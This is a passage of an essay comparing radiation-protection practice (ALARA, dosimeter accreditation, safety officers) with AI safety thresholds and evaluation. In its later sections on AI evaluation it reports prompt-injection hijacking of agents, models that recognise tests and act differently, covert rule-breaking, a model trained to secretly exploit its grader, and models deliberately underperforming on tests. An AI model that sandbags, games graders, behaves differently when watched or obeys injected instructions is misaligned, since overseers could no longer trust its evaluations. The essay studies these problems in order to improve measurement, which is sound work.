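The coefficient is an average over all ages, and children are more sensitive than adults, so these figures probably overstate the risk to workers somewhat. Even so, very few ordinary jobs carry a risk of death anywhere near the one in nine in the bottom row. In 1991 the NRC wanted workers' risk of fatal cancer from radiation to be about the same as the risk of death in other industries. The two risks are comparable only because most radiation workers receive far less than the limit, probably in large part because of ALARA.

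### Deciding whether to buy a shield

Applying ALARA requires a way to decide when a further reduction stops being reasonable. In its own cost-benefit analyses, the NRC values each person-rem avoided at $5,200. A person-rem is a unit of collective dose, the sum of individual doses, so ten people who receive one rem each have a collective dose of 10 person-rem. The NRC calculates the $5,200 figure by multiplying $9.0 million, its estimate of what society will pay to prevent one death, by the cancer coefficient.

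Suppose ten technicians work near a pipe that gives each of them 3 mSv a year. A $60,000 shield would reduce this to 1 mSv and last for ten years.

1. Each technician avoids 2 mSv a year, so together they avoid 20 person-mSv, or 2 person-rem.
2. Over ten years, they avoid 20 person-rem.
3. At $5,200 each, those are worth $104,000.

The shield is worth buying. A second layer, also costing $60,000, would halve the remaining dose, but this would avert only 5 person-rem over the ten years, worth $26,000. The employer can therefore reasonably stop at one layer.

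The answer depends on the dollar value. The NRC also tests its analyses at $2,600 and $7,800. At $2,600, the first shield is worth $52,000 and fails the test, while the second layer fails at all three values. An employer would have to value a person-rem at $12,000 or more to buy the second layer. According to the NRC, many American nuclear companies use values well above the agency's, and the amounts vary widely among companies.

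The calculation also depends on the linear model. Under that model, the first shield prevents an expected 0.012 deaths, which is about a one in 86 chance of saving a life. If doses of 2 or 3 mSv a year are harmless, the shield prevents no deaths and the employer has wasted $60,000.

### The executive order and the attack on ALARA

Opponents of the model have argued this for years. In three petitions in 2015, they asked the NRC to abandon it. Among other changes, they wanted to double the dose limit for workers and drop ALARA, partly on the theory that small doses are good for people. The NRC refused six years later. It found no compelling evidence for the theory and said ALARA had only ever required reasonable efforts.

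President Trump reopened the question on 23 May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which aims to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. He told the NRC to reconsider the linear model and ALARA, and to consider "determinate" limits, meaning fixed doses below which no further precautions would be needed. According to the American Institute of Physics, he criticised the current model in the order for lacking a "sound scientific basis".

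The Department of Energy, which regulates its own laboratories and contractors, acted first, but accounts of what it did conflict. *DOE kills radiation safety standard* (Camacho, 2026) reported that Energy Secretary Chris Wright had ended the department's use of ALARA on 9 January 2026. A week later, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE denies ditching ALARA; review sought in 2025 executive order*, a department spokesperson said that the ALARA standards had not changed "as of now". In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the department had already stopped using ALARA. These accounts are compatible if Wright set the policy in January and the department changed its written requirements later. The department did not change its dose limits.

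The NRC published its own proposal on 1 July 2026. It kept the linear model because it found no alternative with enough scientific support, and it rejected determinate limits for cancer. A 2020 review of low-dose studies had concluded that a threshold, if one exists, is no higher than 10 mSv. A limit that guaranteed no extra cancers would therefore have to be much stricter than the present 50 mSv, and the White House presumably did not want a stricter limit.

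The NRC proposed replacing ALARA with a "graded approach", in which specific doses trigger specific precautions. It argued that the duty was no longer limited to reasonable reductions in practice, so licence holders felt they had to make any reduction available to them, however small. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) gives the agency's examples for workers: training at an expected 1 mSv a year, individual dose monitoring at 5 mSv, and a special extension of the limit at 50 mSv. The extension would let a worker receive up to 100 mSv in one year if the five-year average stayed within the annual limit.

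The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, objected in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* that the NRC was dropping ALARA while confirming the science behind it. The objection has some force, since under a linear model every reduction below the limit prevents some expected harm. But a small benefit can still cost too much, and the NRC could have addressed that by adding a stopping point to ALARA. The proposal partly does this by offering $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable cost, but it would remove the general duty to look for reductions worth making.

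### What the health physicists replied

Health physicists defended only part of the old system. The Health Physics Society (2015) had supported the petitioners' call to re-examine the basis of American standards, though it considered the existing limits adequate. Its president took a similar position at an NRC meeting in July 2025. Lewandowski (2025), in *Health Physics Society Presentation to US NRC*, said that the effects of doses below 100 mSv are not statistically different from zero and that the linear model cannot reliably predict cancers from them. The Society still wanted ALARA for public exposure to controllable sources, because studies cannot rule out small risks.

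Medical physicists made a similar argument in the same series of consultations. In *AAPM Comments to NRC Questions*, McCollough accepted that most recent studies support the linear model for radiation protection, but called it inappropriate for estimating the health effects of low doses across large populations. That objection is relevant to the shield calculation, which covers only ten technicians but uses the same method of adding up small doses and converting the total into a fraction of a death.

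Individual health physicists disagreed about the details in 2026. Amir Bahadori, a CHP and professor at Kansas State University, told the American Nuclear Society that the proposal was generally consistent with the science but left out important studies that support the linear model. Two large studies of radiation workers have so far found a linear association between dose and some cancers, even at low doses. Nicole Martinez, a CHP at Clemson University, supported the graded approach but thought workers should get individual dosimeters at 1 mSv a year instead of 5. She also doubted that the NRC could sensibly extend the annual limit without considering a worker's lifetime dose.

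State regulators worried about how the NRC's changes would affect their own rules. In a January 2026 letter, the Conference of Radiation Control Program Directors warned the NRC that changes could lead to higher routine doses. When the proposal came out, the Health Physics Society (2026) asked for another 15 days to study it because many other agencies build on the NRC's rules. Eleven state attorneys general wrote in *Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026) that the NRC had refused every request for more time. The comment period closed on 31 August, and the NRC planned to issue final rules in November.

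### What a disputed number does to a profession

Health physicists have kept working through decades of this dispute. They agree on the unit of dose, how to measure it and the danger of large doses. Most also accept the present limits, even when they doubt the model regulators use to justify them. A profession can apparently manage with a disputed number if its members agree on what the number measures and somebody has the authority to set it.

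The greater threat is to professional judgement. A technician or a computer can compare dose records with a limit, but deciding whether a shield is reasonable takes more skill. ALARA gave health physicists a legal duty to cite when they recommended a shield, and the graded approach would replace part of their judgement with a table of doses. The NRC sees this as removing subjectivity. Martinez suspected that some of the changes would only introduce a different kind of subjectivity, and worried that workers might end up with less information and less say over their exposure.

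The NRC expects the nuclear industry to save only about $9.5 million a year. The agency uses a value of $5,200 per person-rem, so an increase of about 1,800 person-rem in the country's collective dose would cancel out the savings. Bahadori pointed out that workers might also demand higher pay if their doses rose.

The episode also shows how vulnerable a safety rule can be to economic policy. The NRC listed an energy emergency and global competition in technologies such as AI among its reasons for urgency. The limits survived partly because changing them requires a published argument, which critics can examine. AI developers face the same competition and can change their own limits with much less procedure.

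### Capability thresholds

The closest equivalent to a dose limit in AI safety work is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish frameworks based on these thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could create new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

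| | Dose limit | Capability threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets it? | A regulator, after public comment | The developer |
| In what unit? | Millisieverts a year | Usually none |
| Who may change it? | The regulator, by the same procedure | The developer |
| What happens when someone crosses it? | A report to the regulator and possible penalties | Stronger safeguards |

The thresholds are mostly descriptions. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic came closer to a unit in its 2025 policy, where one threshold for AI research concerned a roughly thousandfold increase in "effective compute" within a year. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. Even that measured how fast AI was improving,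 not how much harm would follow.

AI developers can change their own thresholds and safeguards, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have done so. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category and reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In May 2025, about a week before releasing the first model that had to meet the security standard for its third safety level, Anthropic narrowed that standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train or release a model unless the required safeguards were ready, arguing that stopping would achieve little if its competitors carried on.

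Governments have begun to set procedures for limits on AI risk, but developers still choose the limits under both California law and the European Union's code of practice. The California law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow their frameworks, including how they define and assess thresholds. If a developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Developers who sign the European Union's 2025 code commit to defining measurable tiers of risk.

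When a model crosses a threshold, its developer usually adds filters that block dangerous answers, restricts some users' access and protects the model better against theft. Crossing the threshold does not normally break a rule. Anthropic first applied its third level of safeguards in May 2025, and OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology that July. Both companies acted because they could no longer rule out that their models had crossed the threshold, though neither had established that they had. This was sensible, but it made the threshold work more like one of the NRC's trigger doses than like a limit. OpenAI's Critical level is closer to a limit, because the company said it would halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

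### Where the comparison fails

Unlike radiation doses, measures of AI capability cannot be added together. An evaluator cannot add a model's score on a virology test to its score on a hacking test to measure its total danger. No one can add the risks of five models from different companies, each just under its threshold, to find out whether the public's total exposure is acceptable. Some quantities in AI safety work can be added, such as the hours that trust-and-safety staff spend looking at disturbing material, but they measure a different risk.

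The shield calculation is also impossible without a common unit. A developer considering a better filter can estimate its cost, the attacks it would block and the harmless requests it would wrongly refuse. But there is no accepted way to convert those estimates into expected deaths, so nobody can value the filter as the NRC can value a shield. "As low as reasonably achievable" would then mean whatever the developer considers reasonable, and the NRC's complaints about ALARA would apply much more strongly.

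The link between the measured quantity and the harm is also weaker for AI. Health physicists disagree about the risk from low doses of radiation, but their estimates for higher doses rest on decades of data from atomic bomb survivors. No comparable data exist for catastrophic misuse of AI. An evaluator may find that a model answers most of a set of questions about dangerous viruses, but turning that result into a probability of an epidemic requires guesses about who would try to cause one, what else they would need and whether they would get caught. Better ways of measuring capability would not remove the need for those guesses.

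Finally, a radioactive source's activity declines at a known rate and a lead shield keeps working, whereas people who want to misuse an AI system respond to each new filter by looking for ways around it, and they share the ones they find. A model can also become more capable after testing, when somebody gives it better tools or trains it further, and some models behave differently when a test is easy to recognize. A finding about whether a model crosses a threshold therefore needs an expiry date, or a list of changes that would require a new finding.

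### Tiers and action levels

Biosafety, the protection of people from dangerous organisms in laboratories, is a closer model for AI safety than radiation protection is. Anthropic based its safety levels loosely on the four biosafety levels that American laboratories use. At level 1, people work with harmless microbes on an open bench. At level 4, they handle organisms such as the Ebola virus in sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply. Specialists assign a level, which has its own list of precautions, based on how an organism spreads, how severe the disease is, whether a treatment exists and what the laboratory plans to do. Biosafety officers have a professional certification even though their field has no unit of danger comparable to the sievert.

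The same organism may need stricter precautions if an experiment will spray it into the air. AI developers could make similar judgements, since a model may need stronger safeguards if users can connect it to laboratory equipment or if the developer plans to publish its weights, the numbers needed to run a copy.

Written action levels could also make the thresholds less ambiguous. When Anthropic revised its policy in 2026, it said its capability levels had been much more ambiguous than expected, because a model could come close to one without anybody being sure it had crossed. The NRC's graded approach suggests a partial remedy, which is to attach duties to observable results well below the feared level. For example, a particular score on a cheap screening test could require a trial with human novices, and a particular result in that trial could require stronger filters before release. The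 numbers would be somewhat arbitrary, as are 1 and 5 mSv, but an evaluator would know when to act and an outsider could check whether the evaluator had.

An examination could test whether someone can assign a tier, justify it and recognise when new evidence warrants a higher one. But the tiers would need to mean the same thing at every company, and this is where AI is furthest from biosafety. In the United States, two federal health agencies publish descriptions of the biosafety levels, and institutions that receive federal money for certain genetic research must have a biosafety committee with at least two outside members. An evaluator trained on one AI developer's thresholds would have to learn a different set after moving to another developer, and perhaps learn new ones again when that developer revised its framework.

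## Measuring dose and measuring AI systems

Dose limits and capability thresholds are useful only if someone can measure whether they have been reached. In both fields, specialists assess danger from a count, either of light from a dosimeter's crystal or of tasks a model has solved. Radiation laboratories can check their results against known doses, but AI evaluators have very little to check theirs against.

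### From badge to dose record

One common type of badge contains crystals of aluminium oxide. Radiation knocks electrons loose inside a crystal, and some get stuck at defects, where they can stay for months. After one to three months of wear, the badge goes to a laboratory, where a machine shines light on the crystal. This frees some of the trapped electrons, which give off light of another colour as they return to their normal state. A sensor measures that light. With another common type of badge, the laboratory uses heat to free the electrons.

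The raw count needs correcting because crystals differ in sensitivity and each reading uses up some of the signal. *Clinical Validation of myOSLchip system for Radiotherapy Dosimetry* (2024) tested a small dosimeter, read with light, for use in cancer treatment. The correction factors for individual chips ranged from 0.75 to 1.086, and each reading removed 1.6% of the signal. Two hours under a bright blue lamp cleared the remaining signal so the chips could be reused.

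Suppose a reader counts 5,000 flashes from a crystal with a correction factor of 0.96.

1. The corrected count is 5,000 × 0.96 = 4,800.
2. The laboratory has found that this reader gives 2,000 counts per millisievert, so the badge received 2.4 mSv.
3. A control badge that stayed in the office received 0.2 mSv from natural sources, so the worker's dose is 2.2 mSv.

The type of radiation complicates the second step. *Debunking Myths and Urban Legends in Ionizing Radiation Dosimetry* (Passmore, 2026) reports that aluminium oxide reads three to four times too high for the X-rays that hospitals use for scans. Without a correction, an X-ray technologist who received 1 mSv would have 3 or 4 mSv on record. The badge therefore holds several crystals behind different filters. Low-energy X-rays penetrate some filters much less easily than others, so software can estimate the energy from the pattern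 of readings and correct the dose. The laboratory usually reports a deep dose, at 10 mm below the skin, and a shallow dose, at 0.07 mm.

Heat can also free the electrons before a laboratory reads the badge. Passmore's slides show that aluminium oxide lost 67% of its signal after a day at 94°C, while beryllium oxide lost 2%. Passmore runs a badge company that competes with LANDAUER, which uses aluminium oxide. The test was also hotter than the 71°C that a parked car can reach. But a laboratory can measure this kind of error in advance and tell customers not to leave badges on the dashboard.

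The laboratory sends the result to the licence holder, who keeps the worker's record. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standards for Protection Against Radiation* (2022) has separate sections on reporting monitoring results and on telling workers when they have exceeded a limit. At federal nuclear sites, the Department of Energy (2025) requires the dose report to identify the badge, the dates of wear, the technical lead and the version of the software that calculated the dose. If that version is later found to be faulty, the site can work out whose doses to recalculate.

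### Tracing a reading to the national standard

The laboratory gets the figure of 2,000 counts per millisievert by exposing badges to a known dose. It uses a radioactive source or X-ray machine whose output a specialist has measured with an ionisation chamber, in which electrodes collect the electric charge that radiation releases in a small volume of air. NIST, which maintains the national standard, calibrates the chamber. Each step adds some uncertainty and has a record that an assessor can inspect.

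In the late 1970s, Phillip Plato and Glenn Hudson of the University of Michigan ran the first large American trial of badge laboratories. Their procedures manual shows how much work the calibration chain takes. NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, calibrated the trial's chambers before the first test and after the last, and sent five people to review the methods. Plato and Hudson moved the plastic water tank that stood in for a human body until the exposure at its six badge positions differed by less than 1%. They then cut a rigid bar for each source to keep the distance the same every time.

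### Accreditation with known doses

American laboratories that read radiation badges earn accreditation by measuring doses that someone else has delivered. According to NIST's *Ionizing Radiation Dosimetry PT Application* (2023), a laboratory sends a batch of badges from its ordinary stock to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory each month for three months. Staff there expose the badges to undisclosed doses and return them, and the laboratory has 15 business days to report its readings. Most radiation categories require 15 badges, and the main one for X-rays and gamma rays requires 21. The laboratory repeats the test every two years.

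The Health Physics Society (HPS) publishes the test standard, ANSI/HPS N13.11. The Department of Energy's accreditation programme uses the current edition, *Personnel Dosimetry Performance* (2022), but in late 2024 NIST still listed the 2009 edition for its programme. Shortly before the 2022 edition appeared, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the pass criterion as they applied it to laboratories in Taiwan, in *Results of the performance test for quality assessment of personal radiation dosimetry*.

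For each badge, the tester calculates the fractional error, P = (reported dose − delivered dose) / delivered dose. A badge that received 2.0 mSv and reads 2.2 has P = +0.10. The average of these errors is the bias, B, and their standard deviation is the spread, S. To pass, a laboratory needs

B² + S² ≤ L²

where the tolerance L is 0.30 for ordinary X-ray and gamma doses and 0.24 for the large doses of an accident. The table works through two invented laboratories at L = 0.30.

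| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bias, B | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| Spread, S | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| B² + S² | 0.010 + 0.014 = 0.024 | 0.040 + 0.063 = 0.103 |
| L² | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

Laboratory B fails even though its bias and spread are each below 0.30, because the limit applies to the sum of their squares. It would have passed under the 1983 edition, which added the two figures without squaring them and allowed a total of 0.5 in most categories. Clerical mistakes count too. If a laboratory reads 20 of its 21 badges perfectly and misplaces a decimal point on the last, making it ten times too high, B² + S² comes to about 4.

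All eight Taiwanese services passed. The worst result, for shallow dose, was 0.068 against the limit of 0.090. Feng and colleagues found that accuracy varied significantly between services but not with the age of the badges, some of which had been in use for more than 15 years. A laboratory's calibration method seemed to affect accuracy more than the age of its badges did.

Accreditation covers only the categories that a laboratory has passed. A licence holder must use a laboratory accredited for the type of radiation closest to what its workers encounter, and Passmore warns customers against treating accreditation as blanket approval. The Department of Energy says its programme does not evaluate how accurately a site measures dose in real workplaces, where radiation arrives from odd angles and people do not always wear their badges.

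### From a set of tasks to a claim about risk

To test whether a model could help someone break into company networks, an evaluator first collects tasks, perhaps 100 practice exercises in which the model has to find a hidden string of text on a vulnerable computer. The choice of tasks determines what the test measures, much as the filters in a dosimeter badge determine which kinds of radiation it can distinguish.

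The evaluator then writes a prompt, connects the model to a command line, and limits its time, attempts and tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The software that connects the model to its tools is called a scaffold. A good scaffold lets the model take notes, run programs and recover from mistakes.

Scoring is easy when the task is to find a particular string, because the model either finds it or doesn't. To score essays, biology protocols or harmful advice, the evaluator needs human experts or a second model as a judge, and has to check how often those judges are wrong.

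If the model solves 60 of the 100 exercises, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 50% to 70%. This interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of exercises, and excludes any from the choice of prompt, scaffold, token limit and judge.

The last step, inferring risk from the score, takes the same kind of guesswork as estimating the chance of an epidemic from a virology test. Real networks have defenders, and the cybersecurity exercises may be easier than real targets. A health physicist who doubts the cancer model can still record a reliable dose, but an AI evaluator has to defend both the score and the risk inferred from it.

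### Effort, tools and scoring

An AI system's test score depends heavily on how hard the evaluator tries. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, published a test of whether attackers could hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in the emails and documents it reads. The agent ran on a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time, and an evaluator who stopped there would have called the agent fairly secure. After red-teamers from the institute's British counterpart helped develop new attacks, the strongest worked 81% of the time. In a separate comparison, repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

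Computing budgets have a similar effect. In early 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested seven models on simulated networks, including a corporate one that required 32 steps for a full takeover. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the institute saw no sign of a plateau. Such a score is therefore a minimum, since an attacker with more money or time might get further. Dosimetry has no real counterpart to this, because the dose a badge records doesn't rise when the laboratory spends more on reading it.

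The choice of scaffold also affects test results. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmark tests, found in 2025 that changing only the scaffold could move scores on a standard set of programming problems by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. Differences of that size can change the ranking of leading models.

The way an AI system's work is scored can also change the result. In 2025, METR, an American nonprofit evaluator, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from real open-source software projects. Its code passed automatic tests in 38% of attempts. Human reviewers found that none of the passing code was ready to use as it stood, because of problems such as missing documentation and poor code quality. Both scores were accurate measures of different things. Someone worried about cyberattacks might reasonably prefer the automatic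 score, since an attacker doesn't need tidy code.

### When two teams test the same model

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, tested the public release in April 2025 and got about 10%. If Epoch's figure were the delivered dose and OpenAI's were the badge reading, the error would be +1.5, five times the tolerance for a badge.

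That comparison is unfair to OpenAI. The company had tested an earlier version of the model, also called "o3", and had probably used more computing power. Epoch used a newer set of problems, with 290 instead of 180. Neither team necessarily made a mistake, but anyone who saw only the two headline numbers could not have known whether they differed because of an error or because the test conditions were different.

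Badge laboratories avoid most of this confusion by fixing the test conditions in advance. They must be tested with the same type of badge they give to workers. Under the Department of Energy's rules, a laboratory that changes its dose software after failing a category must retest in every category it applied for. A similar rule for changes to a model or scaffold would be burdensome for AI developers that update their products every few weeks.

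Agreement is even harder to reach when the assessment depends on judgement. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues built a procedure for outside assessors, with interview questions, a rubric and a report template (*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, 2026). They tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's housing tool, then interviewed six experts, and found early evidence that it was usable and could identify problems. To test whether the ratings are reliable, two teams would have to assess the same system separately and compare their reports.

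### Models that recognise a test

A dosimeter's crystal responds the same way in a test as in ordinary use, but the people who read it can sometimes tell when they are being tested. In the Michigan trial, described in *Performance Testing of Personnel Dosimetry Services*, Plato and Hudson (1980) tested seven commercial laboratories both openly and in secret, with a power company posing as an ordinary customer for the secret tests. The laboratories failed more often in the secret tests. Plato and Hudson attributed part of the increase to the awkward arrangement, since the go-between had to lie to the laboratories. Some of the test doses were also far above anything the laboratories normally saw, which made them suspicious.

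An AI system may recognise that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. This shows that models can recognise many tests when asked, but not that they behave differently as a result.

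Other work suggests that AI models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test. In September 2025, Anthropic ran an automated audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in about 13% of the transcripts the model's output mentioned that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with detecting tests, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. The same month, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, reported that special training had cut covert rule-breaking by o3 from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. The training also made the model more likely to recognise tests, which may explain some of the improvement.

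In August 2026 the nonprofit laboratory Transluce reported an experiment in which it gave AI models the same tasks and changed only who the user appeared to be. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, when the user appeared to work at an AI laboratory, the models reasoned longer and more critically, then gave more cautious answers. The effects were small on average. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, worried that although older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the user, this was "no longer visible" in newer ones.

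Evaluators disagree about the remedy. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it hasn't detected that it is being observed. Steinhardt objected that random samples of real use don't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are probably right, and the Department of Energy already makes its badge laboratories combine the two approaches, with open tests for accreditation and regular blind tests in between.

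### What would count as calibration

Calibration requires a reference object with a known value. Researchers can make one by training a model to have a hidden property. In March 2025 Anthropic described an exercise in which it trained a model to secretly exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers. Four teams who didn't know this objective had three days to investigate. Three found it. The fourth, which could question the model but couldn't examine its internal workings or training data, did not.

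The UK institute and its partners ran a harder test in 2025. One team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed when they detected a test. A second team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. The result was discouraging but, like a failed badge test, useful because the investigators could find out that they were wrong.

A regular exchange between evaluation laboratories could build on these exercises:

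- A reference laboratory prepares several versions of an openly available model, with planted abilities, weaknesses or hidden behaviours that it has checked.
- Each participant receives the models under code numbers and tests them with its normal staff and methods.
- Participants report their estimates, with uncertainties, before anybody reveals the answers.
- The reference laboratory publishes each participant's bias and spread.

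Participants could pass such a test and still miss a behaviour that arose naturally, since planted behaviours may be easier or harder to find. The badge programmes have a similar limitation. Unlike radioactive sources, reference models would also become less useful once their answers were public. The answers could enter the training data of later models or become known to participants, so somebody would have to keep making new reference models.

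Evaluators could report uncertainty more fully without waiting for an exchange. METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long human experts take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's first estimate in late 2025 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is about 11 times the bottom, partly because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Publishing the interval was good practice. Its width shows how little one can conclude from a single figure, which matters particularly if a developer has promised to act at a particular level.

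### What the measurement institutes have built

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It is part of NIST, so the agency that accredits badge laboratories also employs some of the government's AI evaluators. In September 2025 CAISI compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones on 19 benchmarks. It found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents running on the American models. CAISI also has a mandate to promote American AI, which is a reason for another laboratory to repeat the comparison.

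CAISI's methodological work may matter more for a future profession. In January 2026 it published draft practices for automated benchmark tests, covering how to choose, run and report them. A NIST report the next month distinguished a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its likely accuracy on similar questions, and offered statistical models for estimating the latter with a realistic margin of error.

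The UK's AI Security Institute released Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations, in 2024. Other evaluators have adopted it, which removes one source of disagreement between teams. By December 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models. It reported that its experts needed 10 minutes to find a general way around one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than 7 hours for a model released six months later. Hours of expert effort give evaluators a unit of measurement, but the result depends on which experts do the testing.

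Britain is also planning an AI Centre for Measurement. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute are to have central roles. The National Physical Laboratory keeps the country's measurement standards, including those for radiation dose. Its long experience of comparing laboratories' measurements would be more useful to AI evaluators than another benchmark.

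An international network of government institutes ran three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025, in which members tested the same models and compared methods. The exercises were meant to develop common practice, a stage that comes before tests a laboratory can fail.

### Whether a profession can start with crude instruments

Krywko reports that no standard exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves, and the evidence on scaffolds, budgets and test recognition suggests that measurements of AI systems are unreliable. Critics of an AI safety profession can argue that nobody should certify practitioners who rely on such measurements, but the history of dosimetry makes that conclusion hard to accept.

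Health physicists issued their first certificates in 1960. *The National Personnel Radiation Dosimetry Accreditation Program* (Gladhill, Horlick and Eisenhower, 1986) recounts that state radiation officials held a workshop on badge services in 1973 and concluded that the services were still not reliable enough. In the Michigan trial that followed, the 59 laboratories passed only 23% of the category tests in the first round and 35% in the second. Few had been calibrating their badges with the sources that the draft standard required. Some sent their badges in shoeboxes, and others misplaced decimal points.

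The test was also crude. Plato and Hudson took it using random numbers instead of readings and passed 52% of the dose ranges, although they never passed a whole category. At the lowest doses, the tolerance was so wide that a laboratory could pass by reporting zero for every badge. They also admitted to a dilemma over the pass mark. They didn't want to choose a rule to produce a convenient pass rate, but they knew that a rule most laboratories failed would probably delay compulsory testing, perhaps permanently.

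NIST's accreditation programme opened in January 1984, and laboratories passed about 93% of the 316 category tests in its first 18 months. Part of the improvement came from an easier rule, which counted the spread in readings once instead of twice. The group of laboratories had also changed, with power companies now making up most of the participants. But Gladhill and colleagues also describe assessors helping laboratories find calibration and software errors, and every laboratory that had retaken a failed test by then had passed. Results for finger and wrist badges improved later. Pacific Northwest Laboratory found in 1987 that processors met a draft standard about 60% of the time. *Performance testing of extremity dosimeters* reports that this rose to 87% in the third round.

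Health physics had a certification examination for 24 years before it gained a national accreditation programme for its main instrument in 1984. If health physics was already a profession by then, reliable measurement cannot be a precondition for one.

The precedent is of limited help to AI safety work, however, because AI evaluators often lack a true value to compare their results with. Health physicists inherited a unit that radiologists had agreed on in 1928, and in the 1970s Plato and Hudson knew the dose rates of their sources to within about 3%. When a badge was wrong, somebody could show by how much. Even a badge with a 50% error could distinguish a worker who had received 2 mSv from one who had received 50 mSv. An error in an AI evaluation can go unnoticed until someone else puts more effort into testing the system.

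They could still organise around finding those errors, which is partly what health physicists did. In 1975 their professional society, the Health Physics Society, set up the working group that turned a draft into the badge standard. The group's chair, Margarete Ehrlich of the National Bureau of Standards, had written the draft. Most of the country's badge laboratories later failed the test set out in the standard.

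## The officer with authority to stop work

Somebody has to act on a dose reading or a test score. In American radiation protection, that person is the radiation safety officer, and the licence holder must give the officer the power to stop unsafe operations. AI developers and online platforms have senior safety and compliance posts with some of the same features, but any power the people in them have comes mostly from their employer.

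### How a hospital appoints its officer

Under Part 35 of the NRC's regulations, a hospital's management appoints the officer, who must agree in writing to be responsible for carrying out the radiation protection programme. Management must also put the officer's authority and duties in writing. *§ 35.2024 Records of authority and responsibilities for radiation protection programs* requires the hospital to keep both documents, signed by the officer and management, for as long as it holds the licence, so an inspector can check years later what the officer agreed to do and what authority management granted.

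The hospital must give the officer enough authority, time, resources and "organizational freedom" to do four things:

- identify radiation safety problems
- start, recommend or provide corrections
- stop unsafe operations
- check that the corrections have happened

The Health Physics Society's *What are the qualifications for a radiation safety officer (RSO)?* reproduces NRC guidance for manufacturers, which calls for the officer to have "independent authority to stop operations". This presumably means the officer can stop work without first asking the manager whose schedule it would delay.

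Part 35 requires a hospital that offers two or more of the main kinds of radiation treatment to have a radiation safety committee. The officer sits on it with a representative of management, a representative of the nurses and a doctor authorised for each kind of use, though Part 35 does not explicitly give the officer direct access to top management.

A hospital can revise its protection programme without asking the NRC if the revision stays within the regulations and the licence, but the officer and management must both approve it first. The officer may delegate tasks to an associate, but not authority for the programme. Illinois's radiation rules, in the Illinois General Assembly's *TITLE 32*, contain the same restriction.

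### Three routes to the post

| Route | What the candidate needs |
| --- | --- |
| Board certification | A certificate from a specialty board that the NRC or a state recognises |
| Training and supervised work | 200 hours of classroom and laboratory training, a year of full-time work under an existing officer, and an experienced officer's written statement that the candidate can do the job independently |
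| Existing authorisation | A recognised certificate in medical physics, or a place on a licence as a doctor, medical physicist or nuclear pharmacist, plus safety experience with similar uses of radiation |

Whichever route they take, candidates also need training in the safety, regulatory and emergency procedures for the hospital's own uses of radiation. Their training must be from the past seven years unless they have kept it current.

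Under one set of conditions, a recognised board must require candidates to have a science degree and five years of professional experience and to pass an examination, which closely resembles the requirements for the CHP. By the second route, someone can become a hospital's safety officer after a year of supervised work, whereas the CHP normally requires six years of experience.

The second route is the more useful precedent for AI because it does not depend on a professional certificate. A legislature could require AI developers to appoint a qualified officer before anyone had written an examination. But this route needs an existing officer to supervise the candidate, and the first AI officers would have nobody to learn from. When the NRC revised its training rules, it dealt with a milder version of this problem by letting officers already named on a licence on 14 January 2019 continue with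 the same uses. A similar clause for AI would have the same drawback as the 1960 exemptions, because the first people to hold the job would define what it required.

### Whose licence it is

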